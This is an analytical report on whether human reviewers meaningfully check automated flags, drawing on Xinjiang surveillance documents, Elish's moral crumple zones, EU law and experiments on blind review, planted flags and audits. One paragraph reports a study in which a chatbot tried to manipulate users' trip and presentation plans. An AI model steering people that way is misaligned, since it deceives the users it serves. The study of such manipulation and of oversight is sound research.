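Police, village organisations and visiting teams had orders to enter homes, ask questions and "investigate thoroughly", then report back in text and data forms. Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, wrote by hand on the bulletin that prefectures should examine people more intensively. He wrote similar notes on other bulletins. On *Bulletin No. 2* (2017), which listed 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas, he asked local officials to arrange examinations. On *Bulletin No. 20* (2017), he asked for "verification and investigation".

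The officials mostly had to find out where the person was and which measure to apply. They were to choose the measure by the weight of the tags the platform had attached to the person, with more tags calling for harsher treatment. The command treated anyone hard to check as a greater danger, "risks within risks", so a failed check counted against the person. When records showed that somebody had died or did not exist, officials were to start a search. The instructions mention the possibility of "no problem" only for public officials, who could sort the matter out with their employer and write a guarantee.

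This is one week's report by a security command to its superiors, and local officials who knew what their superiors wanted may have inflated the numbers. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents fabricated. If they are genuine, nearly 16,400 people were detained within six days of being flagged. Officials visited homes and filled in forms, but had no way to record that the platform had made a mistake about an ordinary resident.

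### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from cars, whose crumple zones absorb the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator.

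Her oldest case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. The design of the control room, and managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter, got far less attention.

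In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Before investigators reported their findings, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Investigators found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that Uber's system disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

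A reviewer who sees one line of a conversation is in much the same position as the operators reading the wrong tank. But Elish doesn't think operators get the blame in every automated system. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the blame went to its manufacturer. Technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard of the overdoses. She argues that moral crumple zones are more likely straight after a highly publicised accident.

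By that reasoning, a flag reviewer has more to fear from a missed attack, which becomes public immediately, than from a mistaken arrest, which comes to light slowly or never. Tumbler Ridge is a partial exception because British Columbia is suing the company and its chief executive.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who researches algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can use the presence of a human reviewer to defend a tool it could not otherwise have defended, and the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer when the tool fails.

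One of his examples is from Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurry image from a shop's camera. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then confirmed the match by picking Williams out of a set of photos. The police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work. The detectives had been sloppy, but the department had relied on them to catch the tool's many errors, and it kept using the tool.

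Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would require them to show that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. They would then submit this evidence to public review.

Review sometimes works better than his argument suggests, as one of his own examples shows. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about possible child neglect used a risk score that was sometimes wrong because of a technical fault, and they overrode many of the wrong scores. They could compare the score with the caller's account, the kind of information that a reviewer with a bare excerpt lacks. Another example is the German police, who reject almost half of the reports they receive. The evidence shows only that an agency can't assume people will oversee software, not that they are unable to.

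His argument about legitimacy also depends on what agencies would do without a reviewer to point to. A school board or city council might well refuse to buy a tool that acted alone but accept one with a nominal reviewer. The command in Xinjiang didn't need to reassure anybody. It probably ordered home visits because it needed people to find and detain the suspects.

Another defense of human review is that somebody has to answer for an arrest, and software can't. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable because machines cannot be accountable to society in the same way, but she objects to blaming the nearest human. A rule that assigned responsibility to the official who set the threshold or the monthly target would meet this need just as well, and that official could actually have changed the result.

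### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions made with the person's explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law that protects the person's interests. Because the right applies only to solely automated decisions, organisations have a reason to add a human reviewer. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can avoid these protections merely by setting up a human review department.

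According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, European data protection authorities want human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". They say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Britain's regulator says that the rule on automated decisions still applies if somebody has "rubber-stamped" the decision.

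The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, which weakens the defence that a person gave the final approval. By analogy, a flag that reviewers almost always confirm might count as the decision, but the court was ruling on credit scores and might not treat a moderation queue the same way.

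An earlier ruling, from June 2022, is more relevant to security flags. Under EU law, airlines pass passengers' booking data to the police, whose software compares it with databases and preset criteria. A person must review every match before the authorities act on it. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers found the match to be wrong for at least five out of six people flagged. This is the best official evidence in this section that human review can be more than a formality.

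The court also told governments to support that review with clear rules and objective criteria, and to give the reviewer's conclusion precedence over the software's. It ruled out systems that change their own criteria as they learn, partly because nobody might be able to work out why they had flagged a passenger. Many message classifiers and language models would raise the same concern, since a reviewer can't trace a score of 0.92 back to a reason.

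Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and is taking effect in stages, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in policing and immigration. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and overrule their output, and stop them. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The experiments described earlier suggest that awareness alone helps only somewhat.

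These laws leave out much of the surveillance described here. The GDPR doesn't cover national security, and a separate directive with similar wording covers the police. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency in an EU country that scans intercepted messages therefore has to satisfy human rights law and its own country's rules, but not Article 22 of the GDPR or Article 14 of the AI Act.

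### Telling real review from nominal review

The most useful thing to find out about a review process is what happens after a reviewer says no.

| Case | What a "no" did | What the outcomes show |
|---|---|---|
| School officials in Lawrence, Kansas | Closed the alert | They dismissed almost two-thirds |
| German federal police, reports of abuse material | Kept the report from going further | They rejected 48% in 2024 |
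| Öztürk's visa | Went into a memo | A superior revoked the visa the same day |
| Xinjiang, June 2017 | The bulletin has no such outcome | At most 419 of 24,412 cleared |
| West Bank arrests | Unknown | The army publishes no figures |

A high rejection rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful, as shown by the brokerage supervisors who cleared every fraudulent email. Logs of review times can help, because careful checks vary in length when some flags are much easier than others. If every flag takes about eight seconds, the reviewers are probably not opening the conversation.

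If an agency's flags double and the same staff still clear the queue every evening, they either had plenty of spare time before or now spend half as long on each message. A growing backlog suggests that staff are still reading the messages.

The dates in a case file can show that a review was used to justify an arrest already decided on, as when a commander chose the suspect before an analyst pulled the messages. In a real review, somebody reads the message before anybody decides on the arrest, and the written reason refers to what the message meant.

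Finally, a real reviewer should be able to say what would have changed her mind. A school official in Lawrence could say that proof the flagged text was homework would have done so. The American officials who revoked students' visas on the grounds that they supported terrorism had no agreed definition of support, so it is unclear what a student could have shown them to change their minds.

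## Ways to make reviewers judge for themselves

A reviewer with a clear rule and the authority to overrule the software may still accept its label, because she saw the label first or because she has only 50 seconds to decide. Her organisation can change what she sees, have someone else judge the same message, or mix in flags whose correct answer it already knows. Most of these measures take time, and researchers have tested few of them on professional message reviewers.

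### Judging before the label appears

In the simplest version of blind review, the reviewer reads the message and records an answer before seeing the software's verdict. She may then change her answer.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 professional veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's verdicts from the start, and eight had to give their own answers before seeing them. The first group accepted 71% of the findings that the system had flagged, and the second accepted 65%. With so few people, that gap could be chance (p = 0.07).

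The results around the threshold are clearer. The system put a red triangle beside any finding that scored 0.6 or more. Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 48% of the findings that scored just above 0.6 and 20% of those just below, a gap of 28 points. Among those who answered before seeing the triangles, the figures were 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. Findings that score 0.59 and 0.61 hardly differ, so the triangle probably explains much of the difference between the groups.

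Radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray whether or not they answered first. On the findings where experts disagree least, those who answered first were right more often when the system was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). The system was right 94% of the time, so answering first did not improve their accuracy overall. In a queue where nearly every flag is false, the same change in behaviour would make reviewers more accurate.

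The radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the verdict. Many of the amateurs in the Spanish courtroom experiment gave up correct answers after seeing it, so professionals may be less easily swayed. That helps the person flagged only if the reviewer's first answer was careful. In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found that psychologists trusted AI advice more, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. A reviewer who hastily read the message about Dan as a threat would take the label as proof that she was right.

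### Evidence without a verdict

The software can also point to relevant parts of a conversation and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. The toxicity experiment by Guo and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest test of this for messages. They preregistered it, fixing their analysis plan in advance. Each of the 232 paid online volunteers judged 28 conversations, seven with each kind of help.

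| Help on the screen | Correct answers | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 46.0–53.9% |
| An AI verdict alone | 48.2% | 43.8–52.3% |
| General cues, such as "contains insults" | 48.0% | 44.0–51.9% |
| Pointers to evidence that earlier annotators tended to miss | 60.9% | 56.7–65.1% |

A pointer named a pattern, such as "promotes violence" or "offers safe alternative", quoted a short excerpt and explained it in a sentence. The general cues also described the text but didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from showing people what an earlier reader had overlooked. To learn this, the model needed about 800 conversations that many people had already labelled. The pointers helped some participants a lot and others hardly at all.

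Across the test data, the earlier annotators' label, which every participant saw, matched the majority view 85% of the time. Someone who copied it would probably have done better than every group, unless the experiment used unusually hard conversations, so these participants were not deferring too much. The pointers improved their judgments, but the experiment can't show whether pointers would help a reviewer resist a wrong flag.

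The wording of a flag can matter too. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of crisis-line calls and choose whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers had trained one model to favour the police when the man in crisis was Black or Muslim. When it recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high, and they sent the police to Black and Muslim men more often than to others. Clinicians without advice showed no such bias. When the same model only "flagged this call for risk of violence", it had no detectable effect on clinicians' decisions.

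That is encouraging for a school, which could leave "notify police" off the screen. It helps less when a reviewer's whole job is to confirm or reject "risk of violence", because the flag itself is already a recommendation.

### Making people stop and think

Doctors and pilots use checklists and pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted the idea for AI advice. They asked 199 online workers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a picture of a meal, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some workers saw the suggestion at once. Others had to click, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds before seeing it.

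When the AI's suggestion was wrong, 64% of people who were shown it right away followed it, compared with 48% of those who had to click to see it, answer first or wait. None of these three designs was clearly better than the others. But when the suggestion was wrong, only 27% of people using these designs found the right ingredient, compared with 49% of people who had no AI help.

The designs made no difference to accuracy when averaged over right and wrong suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the designs also made people follow correct advice less. Participants found the designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust a system less when they were better at catching its mistakes. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most, so the designs may help a moderator less near the end of a 1,500-item shift.

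An organisation might first try asking reviewers to write down a reason, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test that. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a preregistered test of something similar. Its 150 participants planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, and without help they went along with 71.7% of its steering. A warning beside the chatbot's message cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the researchers detected no benefit over having no help, though with only 30 people in each group they could have missed a modest one. The paper also cites a 2026 study of mental health emergencies in which forcing people to think failed to counter a biased AI system.

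In other experiments, people saw only part of the explanation for a suggestion and had to work out the rest. According to *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, this made them follow wrong suggestions less often, but full explanations worked better.

Written reasons may still be useful as a record, since Meta couldn't explain the wampum belt mistakes without them. Requiring them only for confirmations takes little time. The careful team in the earlier example, which accepts 5% of false flags, confirms about 586 flags a day, so at a minute each the reasons would take under ten of its 140 hours. The question should be specific. A reviewer could write "contains a threat" for every flag in the queue, but being asked "What harmless meaning did you rule out, and how?" would lead them to check the thread to find out who Dan is.

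### A second reviewer

Having two people judge the same flag without seeing each other's answers can remove most false confirmations, if their mistakes are unrelated. Of the careful team's 586 confirmations, 86 are real threats and 500 are harmless. An equally accurate second reviewer would confirm about 81 of the threats and 25 of the harmless messages. The share of confirmed messages that are real threats would rise from 15% to about 76%, with 586 reviews added to the original 10,090.

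That gain disappears if both reviewers make the same mistakes, as they did with the wampum belt post. Hiding the software's label from both removes one cause of shared mistakes. The radiologists who saw the AI system's verdicts from the start agreed with one another more than those who gave their own answers first (0.55 against 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but were hardly more accurate.

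The second reviewer also must not be able to guess the first reviewer's answer. If she receives only flags that the first reviewer confirmed, she already knows it. Mixing in an equal number of rejected flags would hide the answer and bring the extra work to about 12%.

### Planted flags

A planted flag is a message that the organisation knows to be harmless, placed in the queue with a label and score like any other. The share of planted flags that reviewers confirm directly estimates the share of false flags they accept, without the separate estimate of precision that the acceptance-rate formula needs. If reviewers confirm 60 out of 200, the true share is probably between 24% and 37%. At three minutes each, 200 planted flags take ten hours to review, or half an hour a day over a month of working days.

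The organisation should plant realistic threats too, especially where nearly all flags are false. Airports have done this for years, and many countries require it. As Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to pictures of passengers' bags, partly to improve detection and partly to identify screeners who miss too many.

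It may also keep people alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets, and decided faster that an image had none, when 2% of the images contained a target than when 50% did. Threats make up only 0.9% of the flags in the example.

Some of the airport images look unrealistic, which could make them less useful. A planted message without a believable conversation around it would have the same weakness, and it couldn't test whether reviewers open the thread. Old flags that turned out to be wrong, such as the photography students' pictures in Lawrence, would make better material with the names removed. If a reviewer confirms a planted flag, somebody must intercept it before a counsellor or the police act on it.

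*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for staff who handle alerts from software that monitors AI systems. It notes that nobody has yet run or published a comparable test of those reviewers.

### Decision times and blind audits

Platforms already log decision times, so checking them takes almost no extra work. Guo and colleagues planned to exclude anybody who took a median of under five seconds per conversation, and an organisation could use a similar floor to find reviewers who can't have read the messages. Above the floor, decision times are much less informative. The two groups of radiologists took equally long but differed in how far they followed the AI system. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, write that there is no simple way to measure how engaged somebody is in such a decision. Reviewers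 who know that their employer punishes fast decisions can also leave a message open for longer. A record of whether they opened the thread would be harder to fake.

In a blind audit, people with plenty of time judge a random sample of flags that have already been decided, without seeing the label, the score or the first reviewer's answer. Blind audits are very good at exposing wrong confirmations. The hurried team in the earlier example confirms 7,086 flags a day, of which 86 are real threats. Auditors who checked 50 of the confirmed flags at random would expect to find about one real threat. At ten minutes per flag, the check would take little more than a working day.

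Audits are much worse at finding missed threats. A random sample of 200 of the careful team's rejected flags has only about a one in ten chance of including any of the four or five threats the team missed. Planted threats are a better test of whether reviewers miss threats.

### How many flags a team can check

Each of these measures works only if the reviewer has time to think. An organisation can find out how many flags it can afford by turning round the earlier formula for seconds per flag:

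flags a day = reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ minutes per check

In a proper check, the reviewer judges the message before seeing the label, reads the thread and the writer's history, sometimes asks a translator, and writes a reason. If this takes ten minutes, 20 analysts working seven hours each can check 840 flags a day. The software produces 10,090 a day, so the organisation would have to cut the number of flags about twelvefold or employ 240 analysts.

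The usual way to cut flags is to raise the threshold. How many real threats this misses depends on how well the scores separate threats from harmless messages. If the two sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the 840 highest-scoring flags would include about 72 of the 90 real threats. If scores above the old threshold don't help distinguish threats from harmless messages, those 840 flags would include seven or eight. The actual number is probably in between, since many of the false alarms in the Twitter audit had very high scores.

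On the favourable assumption, analysts who confirm 95% of real threats and 5% of false flags would confirm about 68 threats and 38 harmless messages. The hurried team confirmed 86 threats and 7,000 harmless messages. Missing 18 more threats is a serious loss if one of them is an attack. But whoever receives 7,086 names a day has the same capacity problem as the analysts, and would probably not get to most of the threats in time either.

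### Letting software settle the easy flags

The organisation could instead let software decide on flags when its confidence is high and send the rest to people. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this and learns from each human answer. On four datasets it needed 25 to 81% fewer human judgements than competing methods. Even an 81% reduction across the whole queue would leave about 1,900 flags, more than twice what the analysts can check.

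The saving also depends on whether the software can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one system needed humans to review 29.6% of cases and the other needed them to review 39.2%.

Some flags will always need a person. Zhang and colleagues separate mistakes that a better model could avoid from cases that are inherently ambiguous, and send the ambiguous ones to a human if the risk is too high. The message about Dan is ambiguous if the software sees only that sentence. As the easy flags disappear from the queue, the average check will take longer.

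Their method also assumes that the human is always right. A hurried reviewer's mistake would become the final decision, and the software would learn to repeat it. The default guarantee limits the overall share of wrong decisions, which offers little protection when threats are rare. A system that rejected every flag in the example would meet a 1% limit while missing every threat. An organisation would have to give missed threats much more weight. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fixed rules for passing on cases widened accuracy gaps between groups of cases. They say their system can reduce these gaps. Under a fixed rule, a school's software might judge most flags on standard English correctly but make confident mistakes on messages in a dialect.

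### What professionals have tried

| Measure | Professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Judging first | 19 veterinary radiologists deferred slightly less | Online workers followed less wrong advice |
| Evidence on the screen | 25 Snapchat moderators worked faster, with no change in accuracy | Online volunteers were 11 points more accurate with pointers |
| Flag without a recommendation | Clinicians resisted a biased model | Non-experts did too |
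| Waiting, or asking for the advice | No test | Online workers followed less wrong advice |
| Written response | No test | No detectable benefit |
| Planted items | Routine for airport screeners | Researchers use planted mistakes in experiments |

Only the Snapchat moderators in the table review messages for a living, and the tags they saw supported a verdict. The evidence for second reviewers, decision-time logs and blind audits comes from company practice and arithmetic, not controlled trials.

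### Where better checking does not help

None of these measures would have protected Rümeysa Öztürk, because the official who reviewed her file had already judged it for himself. If a superior can ignore the reviewer, or a law like Tennessee's requires staff to report a threat whatever they think of it, hiding the label would only help reviewers document their objections better.

Careful checking can do harm when the rule is unjust. Hatch's analysts were looking for people who had protested, and a blind second reviewer would have helped them identify protesters more accurately. In Xinjiang, mostly the same people would have been sent to the camps if reviewers had checked more carefully who had which tags.

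Rejected flags can also hurt people later if they stay on file. At the false-flag rate in the earlier examples, somebody who sends five texts a day would have five or six rejected flags after three years, and the next reviewer might take them as a pattern. An organisation could delete rejected flags as soon as the time for correcting mistakes has passed, and keep only a small random sample, without names, for its auditors.
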